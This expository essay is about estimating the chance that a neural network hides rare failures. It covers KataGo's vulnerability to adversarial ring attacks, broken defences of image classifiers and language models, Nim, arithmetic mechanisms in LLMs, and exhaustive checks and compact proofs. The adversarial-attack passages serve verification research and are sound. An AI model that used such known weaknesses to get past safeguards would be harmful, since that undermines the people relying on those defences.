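Wu has proposed that convolutional networks learn a local procedure for judging whether a group is safe, and that this procedure doesn't generalise to larger groups. Such a procedure could fail in two ways. If each point adds up the liberties recorded at its neighbours, a point in a ring could count the same liberty again when the information comes back around, so a group close to capture would look safe. The rule itself would then be faulty, and extra layers might only add to the error. If the network instead had too few layers to carry the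 information all the way around the ring, more layers would help.

These explanations lead to different predictions about a ring with one link broken. The chain of stones is still almost as long, so a limit on distance should still cause trouble, but a rule that fails only on closed loops should work again. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, a change that barely affected the true state of the game. KataGo's evaluations changed dramatically. Tseng and colleagues found the same with their transformer on a small 11 × 11 board. In a position that Black was winning, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning with the ring closed and 1.7 per cent with one stone changed. On so small a board, length is unlikely to be the main problem.

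The same sort of test reveals a much cruder failure in a Go player built on a language model. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes 1,000 pairs of positions in which a local change decides whether a move puts a group in atari. The model answered "atari" for both positions in 58.1 per cent of pairs and got both right in 14.6 per cent. It seems to react to features of groups with few liberties without reliably counting those liberties. KataGo's failure is far narrower, since it judges nearly all ordinary groups well.

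The network's internal activity also suggests that the closed loop is involved in the mistake. Each layer of KataGo's network contains many channels, which are maps of the board that record different features. Wang and colleagues compared positions with closed and broken rings and found that two or three channels in layer 26 differed across the entire board. Moving a stone had no such effect when the ring was broken in both positions. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. Wang and colleagues caution that the mistake may begin in an earlier layer, and the comparison doesn't show what rule the network follows.

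Other programs share the weakness. Without retraining, the original adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people have beaten several more with rings. The cause is therefore probably something these programs have in common. Convolution is an unlikely cause because the transformer failed too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which both players have the same weakness and neither learns to exploit it. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness, so the explanation based on limited layers remains possible.

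The improvement from extra look-ahead is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had blundered with 1,600. But looking further ahead lets the search reach the capture, which would help whether the network had the wrong rule or merely miscounted.

The nine rounds of training are harder to explain as just a counting error. A human player would see the successive attackers' rings as minor variations, and anyone who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The defenders learned to beat each ring they had met and then lost to the next, which looks more like a growing set of partial rules than a general concept. However, the evidence from paired positions comes from a few hand-picked boards, and a systematic test would vary the length of the ring while keeping it closed.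 The gift attack needs a separate explanation because it involves no ring.

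## The prior probability of a hidden gap

After the same clean search, a gap can be very unlikely in one network and more likely than not in another, because the probability of a gap after the search also depends on p, its probability before the search. People who report a clean search rarely give a value for p. They could estimate it from how often similar networks have had gaps, what behavior the training rewards, how hard the task is to learn, or what researchers find inside the network.

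### How similar networks have fared

The most direct way to estimate p is to count past cases. Image classifiers provide a long record. Attackers can often make them mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, and developers have published many defences, usually reporting that the defended network survived their own attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine such defences from one conference and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, although the developers had tried to adapt their own attacks to the defences. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences for language models, although the developers of most of them had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

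If k of n earlier networks had a gap, and every gap rate was equally likely before the count, the probability p that the next network has a gap is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Thirteen gaps in thirteen networks gives p = 0.93, and seven in nine gives p = 0.73.

The objection is that nobody drew these defences at random. Tramèr and colleagues say they chose theirs to illustrate and teach. Suppose 40 of 100 defences have a weakness that an expert can spot from the description. An expert who picks 13 of those 40 will break all 13, although the right value of p may be as low as 0.4. This objection applies less to the nine defences from 2018, because Athalye and colleagues took the conference's defences that were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but had no proof.

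It is also unclear which networks count as similar. Image classifiers typically have counterexamples close to most images, but an adder has little in common with them. The defended Go networks are a better comparison for another game program. All four lost to new attacks, but four is a small sample and they share much of their training method. Every network belongs to many reference classes, and each may give a different p. Narrow classes are more relevant but have fewer members. The best class is usually other networks from the same training recipe. If researchers can't train enough of these, they can calculate p for several classes and see whether the conclusion changes.

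### What training rewards

Because training rewards average accuracy, it has little effect on how a network handles rare cases. An adder that works when a carry passes through every digit and one that doesn't would almost always get the same score on random training questions. Which one training produces then depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the kinds of function its weights express most easily.

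There is some evidence that neural networks favour simple functions, meaning those with a short description. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis took a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output and set its weights at random ten billion times. Some functions came up many times, and these were mostly simple. If all 2^128 functions that such a network could in principle compute had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The experiment used random weights in a tiny network, so it is only indirect evidence about what training produces in a large one.

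A bias of this kind lowers p when the complete rule is the simplest one that fits the training questions. For example, following the column procedure on every sum is simpler than following it on every sum except those with a full chain of carries. But the simplest rule that fits may have a gap. The one-layer adder, which cannot cascade carries, follows a shorter procedure than the correct one, and both give the same answer on every sum without a cascade.

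Harshay Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in 2020. They trained networks on data where a simple feature and several more complicated ones all predicted the right answer. The networks could rely on the simple feature alone, so they failed when that feature stopped predicting the answer. Simplicity bias can therefore make a network more likely to leave out a refinement that the correct rule needs, even though it makes arbitrary exceptions less likely.

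### A short rule that networks fail to learn

The game of Nim has a short winning rule that is very hard for neural networks to learn. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The rule is to write the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move is losing. Otherwise that player can win by making every column even. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two 1s in each column, so the player to move loses.

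Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained programs to play Nim with AlphaZero's method, which combines self-play and look-ahead much as KataGo's does. The five-heap game had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. With five heaps, the network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones about 90 per cent of the time. With six heaps it was right just over 60 per cent of the time, and with seven about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. The seven-heap game has three winning first moves, and the program did not settle on any of them even after four million visits.

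The difficulty comes from these odd-or-even counts, or parity. A single digit can reverse the answer, so examining all but one heap may still tell you nothing about who is winning. In chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. Training improves a network in small steps, and partial rules help it only if they improve the score. An adder with rules for simple carries gets most sums right, but a partial rule for parity is no better than guessing. Self-play makes this worse because the network learns from the results of games where both players made mistakes. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing on parity.

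They call this a representational bottleneck, but they also cite networks with hand-set weights that compute parity perfectly. So the right weights can exist even when training doesn't find them. A rule that people can state in two sentences may be very hard for a network to learn, so a short description is a poor reason to set p low.

Two control experiments with five heaps support the explanation, though not conclusively. The first replaced the network with tables that had a separate entry for every position. The table for choosing moves was about twice as accurate as the network, but the table for judging who was winning did about as well as the network or slightly worse. In the second, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This game removes parity, but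 it is also much easier in every other way. Zhou and Riis leave open whether an AlphaZero-style program could master Nim, and they suggest that networks designed to ignore the order of the heaps might do better.

A few random positions would expose the seven-heap network's failure, so the five-heap network is a better example of a hidden gap. It gives a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning first move, which is to take the whole heap of nine. But if the opponent starts and takes two counters from the heap of seven, the network gives 97.4 per cent to a losing reply. The only winning reply is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, and the program fails to find it after more than four million visits. A search in which the program always moved first from the standard position could easily miss this failure.

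Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in every legal position. A champion may win by steering the game towards positions it plays well. Winning many games is therefore good evidence that a program is a champion, but the prior probability of a gap somewhere in the legal positions can still be high.

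### Heuristics in language-model arithmetic

Researchers can also look for the procedure inside the network. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B and tested its importance by disabling all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy on the prompts where that heuristic applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent. It didn't fall to zero, partly because several other heuristics also supported each answer.

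A bag of heuristics may not imply as high a p as it first suggests. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from weak combinations of rules rather than missing rules. If so, they may be closer to isolated errors than to gaps, although the comparison doesn't show whether they cluster on particular kinds of sum.

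Further training is also unlikely to replace the heuristics. In the language model Pythia-6.9B, they already explained most of the arithmetic at the earliest point studied, 23,000 steps into a run of 143,000, and then developed gradually into their final form.

Later work has found more structure. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier studies into those that found algorithms and those that found heuristics, but several newer results don't fit neatly into either category. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. While a model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units group with activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed to 573, with only the last digit taken from the other sum. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended change in 51 per cent of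 additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds.

This looks more like column addition than a loose set of patterns. However, the main experiments left out every sum with a carry, which is where the gaps in other adders appeared. In a supplementary experiment on one model, Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. The groups are also very large, including on average about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer in Llama 3 8B, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5 per cent to reproduce the answers.

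In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B reuses one addition mechanism for different kinds of question. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in one layer help to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Clusters of these neurons track the sum in repeating cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A cycle of 10 determines the last digit, and the longer cycles narrow down the rest.

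*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general mechanism like this supports trust in the model on unseen cases, as long as the model keeps using it and it controls the output. Both conditions matter. Llama-3.1-8B got only 82 per cent of the month questions right with offsets of up to a year, and most of its errors were on questions that pass the end of the year. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal sum from wrongly answered month questions into ordinary additions, the model gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, so it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Finding the addition mechanism is therefore a reason to lower p for a gap in addition, but not for a gap in the conversion.

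The wording of a question can cause similar failures. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that all three forms use. When a model solved a problem in one form but not in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same neurons, not from separate mechanisms. That is plausible, but the copied activity comes from layers where the correct answer is already present, so the transfer may have supplied the answer. The correction therefore doesn't show that the model could have worked out the answer from the failed wording.

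### Does a chess network look ahead?

A similar dispute concerns Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program that also combines a network with look-ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the external look-ahead and asked whether the network does something like it internally. If the network works out the consequences of moves, it might handle unusual positions, but if it only recognises patterns, it needs a separate pattern for each kind of position, and the prior probability p of a gap is higher.

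"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles, selected because Leela's network solves them and a weaker network doesn't. In each puzzle, the player to move has one winning line, which consists of a move, the opponent's reply and a further move. The paper reports three kinds of evidence that Leela's network represents that further move.

Researchers replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing it at the square where the later move ends typically weakened the network's preference for the winning first move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The effects were much smaller at other squares unrelated to the first move or the alteration.

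(2) One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from that square back to the square of the first move. Cutting this connection did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.

(3) A simple program that read the network's activity predicted the further move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

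Sceptics reply that a network could pass all three tests by recognising patterns that span several moves. A network that recognises a familiar mating pattern must register that a rook can reach a certain square later, but it may still be unable to calculate in unfamiliar positions. One critic tried Leela's network on 1,895 composed chess problems, which are unlike the positions in ordinary games. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them, but longer mates were no harder for it than shorter ones. Even when it chose the move that leads to mate, its estimated chance of winning was only about 40 per cent, whereas a player who had seen the mate would be nearly certain of winning.

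The reply is that composed problems may be so hard that the network often gets the first move right by luck, which would explain its low confidence. That is why Jenner and colleagues discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. They claim only that look-ahead matters in some complex positions, and they did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. The network could use look-ahead on some tactical puzzles and still get most of its strength from patterns, so the two sides are closer than they appear. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* gives another reason for caution about experiments that alter a network's activity. In a different chess network, changing the activity associated with pinned pieces changed its evaluation of the position, but two control experiments made it less clear what this showed about the network's behaviour.

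Even if the network looks ahead, it doesn't always play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. All three kinds of evidence for look-ahead were present in these puzzles too. In 87 per cent of them the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Weakening its preference for safe moves restored the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

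Sandmann and colleagues then ran the look-ahead used in training on the same positions to see which moves training would have rewarded. On average, 93 per cent of its visits went to the right move. Training would therefore have corrected the network if it had included these positions, but they probably never came up. The network seems to have learned a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games and applied it to rare positions where it is wrong.

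These failures don't quite fit the definition of a gap, because the network has the relevant concept but something else overrides it. They cluster on sacrifices, so a searcher who knew about the preference could find them easily. Evidence of a general algorithm inside a network lowers the probability that a concept is missing but has much less effect on the probability of such failures.

### Two networks with the same clean record

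Suppose an adder and a Go program each survive one search with a power of 0.9 against the gaps of interest. Researchers have already examined 18 adders from the same training recipe and 18 similar Go programs, and found gaps in 3 of the adders and all of the Go programs. The counting rule gives p = 4/20 = 0.2 for the adder and 19/20 = 0.95 for the Go program.

| | Adder | Go program |
|---|---|---|
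| Probability of a gap before the search | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| After one clean search | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| After two, with independent misses | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| After three, with independent misses | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The Go program needs three clean searches to reach roughly the probability that the adder reaches after one. Evidence from inside the networks could change both priors. For example, if researchers found the column procedure in the new adder but in none of the three faulty ones, p for the new adder should be below 0.2.

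The figure for the Go program also depends on why researchers examined its 18 predecessors. If they did so only because they already suspected a weakness, a fair value of p for a new program might be 0.5. One clean search would then leave a 9 per cent chance of a gap instead of 66 per cent. Correcting the reference class this way lowers the probability more than a second clean search would.

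## Checking every input of a small domain

When a domain is small enough, an exhaustive check can run the network on every input and compare each output with the specification. The check has a power of 1 against any gap or isolated error, so a clean result proves that the network makes no error in that domain, whatever the prior probability of a gap.

The time needed to check every input depends on the size of the domain. In addition modulo 113, a common exercise for small networks, the network computes the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 113. Each number lies between 0 and 112, so there are 113² = 12,769 pairs. A network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. At a million inputs a second, checking the addition network takes about a hundredth of a second and checking the other takes 17 seconds. Checking all 10^20 pairs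 of ten-digit numbers would take 3.2 million years. Testers can't halve the work by skipping swapped pairs, because a network may get 446 + 555 right and 555 + 446 wrong.

In *Pentago is a First Player Win*, Irving (2014) worked out the result of all 3.0 × 10^15 positions in the board game pentago. The computation took four hours on a supercomputer running 98,304 threads. At that rate, checking 10^20 sums would take 15 years, and a network probably needs more computation for one sum than Irving's program needed for one position.

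### What a clean check covers

The proof applies to one network, one input format and one way of doing the arithmetic. Computers round the numbers inside a network, and the rounding depends on the hardware, the number format and the order of the operations. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which output gets the highest score.

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a small language model to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic one step at a time. At each step, the model receives three cells of a worksheet and outputs the result, such as a digit and a carry. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur, and checking them all on a laptop took 3.5 minutes. The trained model passed on every input, compared with 12 before training.

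For each view, Mohsenvand also recorded the margin by which the correct output's score exceeded its closest rival's. Rounding that changes each score by at most τ can lower the correct score by τ and raise a rival's by τ, so the correct output stays ahead if the margin is more than 2τ. The smallest margin was 3.02, so no answer changes if every score moves by less than 1.51. Processing several views together changed the scores by at most 1.09 in the batches Mohsenvand tried. Storing the weights of an earlier version in only 4 bits each moved some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, which turned right answers into wrong ones.

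A new device therefore needs a new check. By default, Mohsenvand's software repeats only the tenth of the views with the smallest margins, which is sensible but no longer exhaustive. (Mohsenvand also proves that a clean check of these steps covers numbers of any length, but that takes a theorem about how the steps fit together.)

A check that finds no errors also doesn't show how the network gets its answers. A network can easily store 12,769 answers in its weights, so a lookup table could produce a perfect score on addition modulo 113. Performance on pairs left out of training is better evidence of the mechanism. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs, and it learned to answer the others too, which a table of the training pairs could not do. The mechanism doesn't affect the result within the domain, where every answer is known to be right, but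 it matters for predicting what happens on larger inputs.

### The largest size without an error

Language models accept numbers of any length, so no finite check covers all their arithmetic. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes checking every problem of size 1, then every problem of size 2, and so on until the first error. The model, the task and the prompt stay fixed. Let T_n be the set of all problems of size n or less, and let C be the set of problems that the model answers correctly when it always chooses its most probable next piece of text. The zero-error horizon is then

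max{n : T_n ⊆ C}.

For multiplication, the size of a problem is the larger of the two numbers. A horizon of 126 means that the model correctly multiplies all 126² = 15,876 pairs of numbers from 1 to 126, but makes at least one error when the larger number is 127. Sato found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has this horizon for multiplication and much shorter horizons on three other tasks.

| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | Problems up to the horizon | An error at the next size |
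|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger number | 126 | 15,876 | 10,314 for 127 × 82 (correct: 10,414) |
| Parity: is the number of 1s odd? | Length of the string | 4 | 30 | "Odd" for 11000 |
| Are the brackets balanced? | Length of the string | 10 | 2,046 | "Yes" for a string of 11 brackets |
| Graph colouring | Number of points | 4 | At most 75 | 3 colours for a graph that needs 2 |

Graph colouring is the problem of finding the fewest colours needed so that any two points joined by a line have different colours. The bracket error is especially strange, because a string of 11 brackets can't be balanced in any order.

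The model had to answer the multiplication prompt with only the integer, so the task was closer to mental arithmetic than to written calculation. Writing out the steps would probably help, though Sato found in January 2026 that the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering still often misjudged a string of nested brackets. A model that used a calculator for every product could have an infinite horizon, but Sato wanted to measure what the model can do by itself.

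Newer models have done well on much longer problems. Mohsenvand tested ten of them on 220 sums and products, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. These models could write up to 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, so the results aren't comparable with Sato's. The results also don't establish a horizon, because Mohsenvand tried only 20 problems of each length. A model that fails on one product in a hundred would get all 20 randomly chosen products right 82 per cent of the time.

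### Accuracy and the horizon

Sato also measured multiplication accuracy in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Each model's name gives its number of weights in billions. Accuracy is the share of correct answers over all 9,801 products from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99.

| Model | Accuracy | Horizon | Lowest and highest horizon with five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 55.0% | 0 | 0–10 |
| 1.5B | 75.9% | 20 | 10–20 |
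| 3B | 79.3% | 15 | 9–15 |
| 7B | 93.2% | 22 | 21–22 |
| 14B | 97.1% | 26 | 26–43 |
| 32B | 98.6% | 33 | 33–46 |
| 72B | 98.6% | 42 | 40–45 |

The 32B and 72B models were almost equally accurate, with 140 and 141 errors, but the 32B model's first error came at 34 and the 72B model's at 43. The errors are not spread evenly. If the 72B model's errors were scattered at random, it would have less than one chance in a hundred billion of getting all 1,764 products up to 42 × 42 right. Accuracy also depends on the range tested. Up to 20 × 20, the 7B and 72B models look equally good because neither makes an error.

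The horizon has the opposite weakness, because it depends entirely on the error with the smallest input. Sato notes that a single error at size 10 would lower a model's horizon from 100 to 9, and defends this sensitivity as useful in an alarm. But it also makes comparisons between models unreliable. With the prompt "Compute 34 x 29" and an instruction to act as a calculator, the 32B model's horizon rises to 46 and the 72B model's falls to 40, which reverses their order. For safety-critical work, Sato recommends using the lowest horizon over several prompts. That gives 33 for the 32B model and 40 for the 72B model, so the larger model still ranks higher, but five prompts are a small sample of the ways people ask a model to multiply.

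The horizon also doesn't distinguish gaps from isolated errors, so Sato examined the errors. The smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1, perhaps because it added the numbers. The 32B model's first error was answering 1,006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29, a mistake a person might make by carrying wrongly. Wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, in 58 per cent of the smallest model's errors and 90 per cent of the largest model's. A product's frequency in a large collection of web text predicted whether the small models got it right, but this correlation almost disappeared in the large ones. Sato concludes that larger models rely less on memory and more on an algorithm like long multiplication.

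The results suggest less memorisation, but they are weaker evidence that the network learned an algorithm. A bag of heuristics could produce the same errors if it had a reliable rule for the last digit and rough rules for the size of the answer. Neurons that handle the last digit separately, like those Baeumel and colleagues found for addition, would have this effect.

Sato used several methods to speed up the check. One was to give the model the correct answer and test, in a single pass, whether each digit was the model's top prediction. Another was to process the shared beginnings of questions only once. Together, the methods made some checks about ten times faster. But the number of products grows with the square of the largest factor, so a tenfold speedup extends the range only about threefold.

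### Games with known perfect play

When a game is small enough, a computer can start from the final positions and work backwards to find the best move in every position. These solutions have exposed errors in programs that had seemed nearly faultless.

In *Awari is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) analysed all 889 billion positions of awari, an African board game in which players sow stones around 12 pits and capture them. The analysis took 51 hours on 144 processors and showed that perfect play leads to a draw. They then checked eight games between Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion standard that people had expected to play almost perfectly. Marvin had chosen a correct move in only 82 per cent of cases and Softwari in 87 per cent. Marvin made 13 wrong moves in the deciding game of their match and still won. Some openings that experts had considered drawn turned out to lose.

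These figures make the play look worse than it was, because Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it led to even one fewer captured stone than possible. On average the programs lost about a quarter of a stone per move, and Romein and Bal estimate that either would lose to perfect play by about 27 stones to 21. Each program's wins against the other had still hidden these errors, because its opponent was making errors too.

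A stricter test of general competence counts a move as a mistake only if it changes the result of the game. Haque, Husna and colleagues applied this test to Leela Chess Zero in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*. Complete tables of perfect play exist for chess positions with up to seven pieces, and the researchers tested the program on all the non-trivial endgames with three or four. With four pieces, the strong network made 20 to 80 times fewer mistakes than a network with much less training, but it still made some. Look-ahead corrected most but not all of these. In one position, both the network and a short search selected a king move that only draws, and the program needed 12,000 steps of look-ahead to switch to a winning move.

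Go has no such tables, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But in some endgames, safe stones divide the board into separate regions, and a program can solve each region and combine the results. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo. Their hardest puzzles were 22 endgames from a mathematics book, in which White can win by half a point. With its strong network and 100 visits per move, KataGo found a winning move in 73.6 per cent of them. It found one in 98.3 per cent of 126 positions from later stages of similar games, but many of these had several winning moves.

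A player has to keep choosing correctly to win, so Husna and Müller also had KataGo play the winning side against the solver. KataGo won 90.8 per cent of the games, or 109 of 120 according to the talk by Haque and colleagues. The solver won all 120 from the same side.

More look-ahead did not reliably help. With the strong network, the success rate on the puzzles rose at first and then fell as the number of visits increased to 102,400. In one puzzle, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits, and it estimated its chance of winning at below 40 per cent although the position was a certain win. Husna and Müller report that mistakes were particularly common in endgames with long corridors of moves with similar values, where the network often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. Failures on such a recognisable class of positions look like a gap, unrelated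 to the rings in the cyclic attack.

### From size n to size n + 1

Checking every input up to size n and finding no errors does not prove that the network is correct at size n + 1, but it may be good evidence, depending on why the network got the smaller cases right. Mathematicians have long faced the same problem, because a computer can check a conjecture about whole numbers only up to some limit.

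In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every x from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to x have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) The first exception is x = 906,150,257, so someone who checked the first 900 million cases would have found none.

The Mertens conjecture of 1897 has passed a far longer run of checks. Each whole number is assigned 0 if the square of a prime divides it, and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether it has an even or odd number of prime factors. M(x) is the total of these values up to x, and the conjecture is that M(x) never lies further from zero than √x. According to *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025), M(x) stays within 0.571√x for every x from 2 to 10^16, well inside the conjectured limit.

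Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele nonetheless disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985, without finding a counterexample. The ratio M(x)/√x behaves like a sum of many waves with different frequencies, and it becomes large when enough of the main waves peak at nearly the same point. Rozmarynowycz and Kim (2023), in *A new upper bound on the smallest counterexample to the Mertens conjecture*, explain that Odlyzko and te Riele turned the search for such a point into a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and that a then-recent algorithm could solve this problem. Their proof shows that a counterexample exists but not exactly where it is.

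In *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, Kim and Nguyen (2025) put the first counterexample below about exp(1.96 × 10^19), a number with 8.5 billion billion digits. The waves depend on the logarithm of x, which is only about 37 when x is 10^16 but may be as high as 1.96 × 10^19 at the first counterexample. On that scale, the check had covered very little of the range up to Kim and Nguyen's bound. Predicting the failure from the computed values was also difficult. An earlier numerical study had placed the first counterexample near exp(5.15 × 10^23), far above the later bound.

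Sometimes the checked cases give a warning. *On the Smallest Counterexample to the Log-Concavity of the D'Arcais Polynomials* (2026) examines a family of polynomials, one for each whole number n. The pattern requires the square of one coefficient to be at least the product of its two neighbours, so the ratio of the square to the product must not fall below 1. Along a sequence of numbers with unusually large divisor sums, this ratio falls from about 1.20 near 74 million to 1.04 near 1.1 trillion. A heuristic calculation puts the first failure at 65,214,507,758,400. A tester who recorded the ratios as well as the passes would have seen the margin shrinking during trillions of consecutive passes.

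Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is still open, but most mathematicians believe it. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18. After Pólya and Mertens, that record alone would not be very convincing, but larger even numbers also tend to be sums of two primes in more ways. The number 100 is such a sum in six ways, including 3 + 97 and 47 + 53. A number near n is prime with probability of about 1/ln n, and an even number n splits into about n/2 pairs, so roughly n/(2(ln n)²) of those pairs should consist of two primes. For n = 4 × 10^18 this is about 10^15. A counterexample beyond that point would have no such pairs, where the estimate gives more than 10^15.

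This argument treats the primes as random, which they are not. The same approach does less well on the Mertens conjecture. If coin tosses decided the +1s and −1s, M(x) would pass √x repeatedly, so the approach correctly predicts that the conjecture fails, but it wrongly puts the first failures far below 10^16. Goldbach's conjecture has better support, because a refined version of the estimate, which G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published in 1923, closely matches the counts in the checked range. Mathematicians have also proved weaker statements, such as Chen Jingrun's theorem that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors.

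Extrapolating from a network's clean record needs a comparable reason, and a network usually gives more cause for doubt than a conjecture does. Training covers a limited range of sizes, so it would not be surprising if a network failed just beyond that range, as the Neural GPU networks did on longer carries. Testers could record the smallest margin at each size and see whether it shrinks, although a comfortable margin can also mislead, as it did with the Mertens conjecture.

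The best reason to expect a result from small inputs to hold for larger ones is an argument that connects one size to the next. Column addition follows the same procedure for any number of digits, so finding that procedure inside a network supports a prediction about longer sums, provided that the network can still carry it out at that length. For some kinds of network, a theorem may even give a size beyond which no further checking is needed.

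## Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates of accuracy

An exhaustive check requires no knowledge of how a network works, but someone with that knowledge may be able to prove something about every input with far less computation. A compact proof is a formal proof, much shorter than an exhaustive check, that bounds a network's accuracy.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote such proofs for 151 small transformers. They trained each one from a different random starting point to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 16,777,216 possible inputs, so they could also check every one and compare the proofs with the networks' actual accuracy. The networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per network. A network with that accuracy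 would answer 1,000 random inputs without a mistake 45 per cent of the time.

### How the network finds the largest number

Each network has a single attention layer, which gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each number has a row of 64 scores, one for each possible answer. The network takes the weighted average of the four rows, adds a small contribution from the last number in the sequence, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

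Gross and colleagues found two patterns that explain most of the network's behaviour. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. For nearly every number, the highest output score goes to that number itself, so the network copies whichever number gets the most weight. Given 10, 15, 3 and 12, for example, 15 gets 97 per cent of the weight, about 40 times as much as 12, so the network outputs 15.

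The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. This barely affects average accuracy, because all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000. The order of the numbers also has little effect. When the researchers removed the effect of position on the weights, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

### Three proofs of different lengths

Each proof combines a computation on the network's weights with a general argument that, for any network of this design, the result never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

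The brute-force proof is an exhaustive check, so it gives the exact accuracy.

The cubic proof uses the fact that the network takes a weighted average. An average can't be worse than its worst member, so the network should get a mixed input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These contain at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last in the sequence and one other. The number of such combinations grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which gives the proof its name. For the input 20, 50, 35, 40, the proof keeps the 50 and the final 40 and fills the other places with copies of numbers already in the input, giving inputs such as 20, 50, 20, 40 and 35, 50, 35, 40. If the network gets all of these right, it also gets the original right. The full argument is more complicated, because changing a number also changes the weights. A cruder version that let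 the weights take any values would give a bound of 0 per cent, since the largest number could then get no weight. The cubic proof also assumes that the positions of the numbers have the worst possible effect.

A sub-cubic proof avoids checking all these combinations by grouping all sufficiently small numbers together and assuming the worst of them is present. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the input as wrong. Some versions also replace the table of attention scores with its main pattern, a steady increase with the size of the number, and assume that whatever the pattern leaves out does as much harm as possible.

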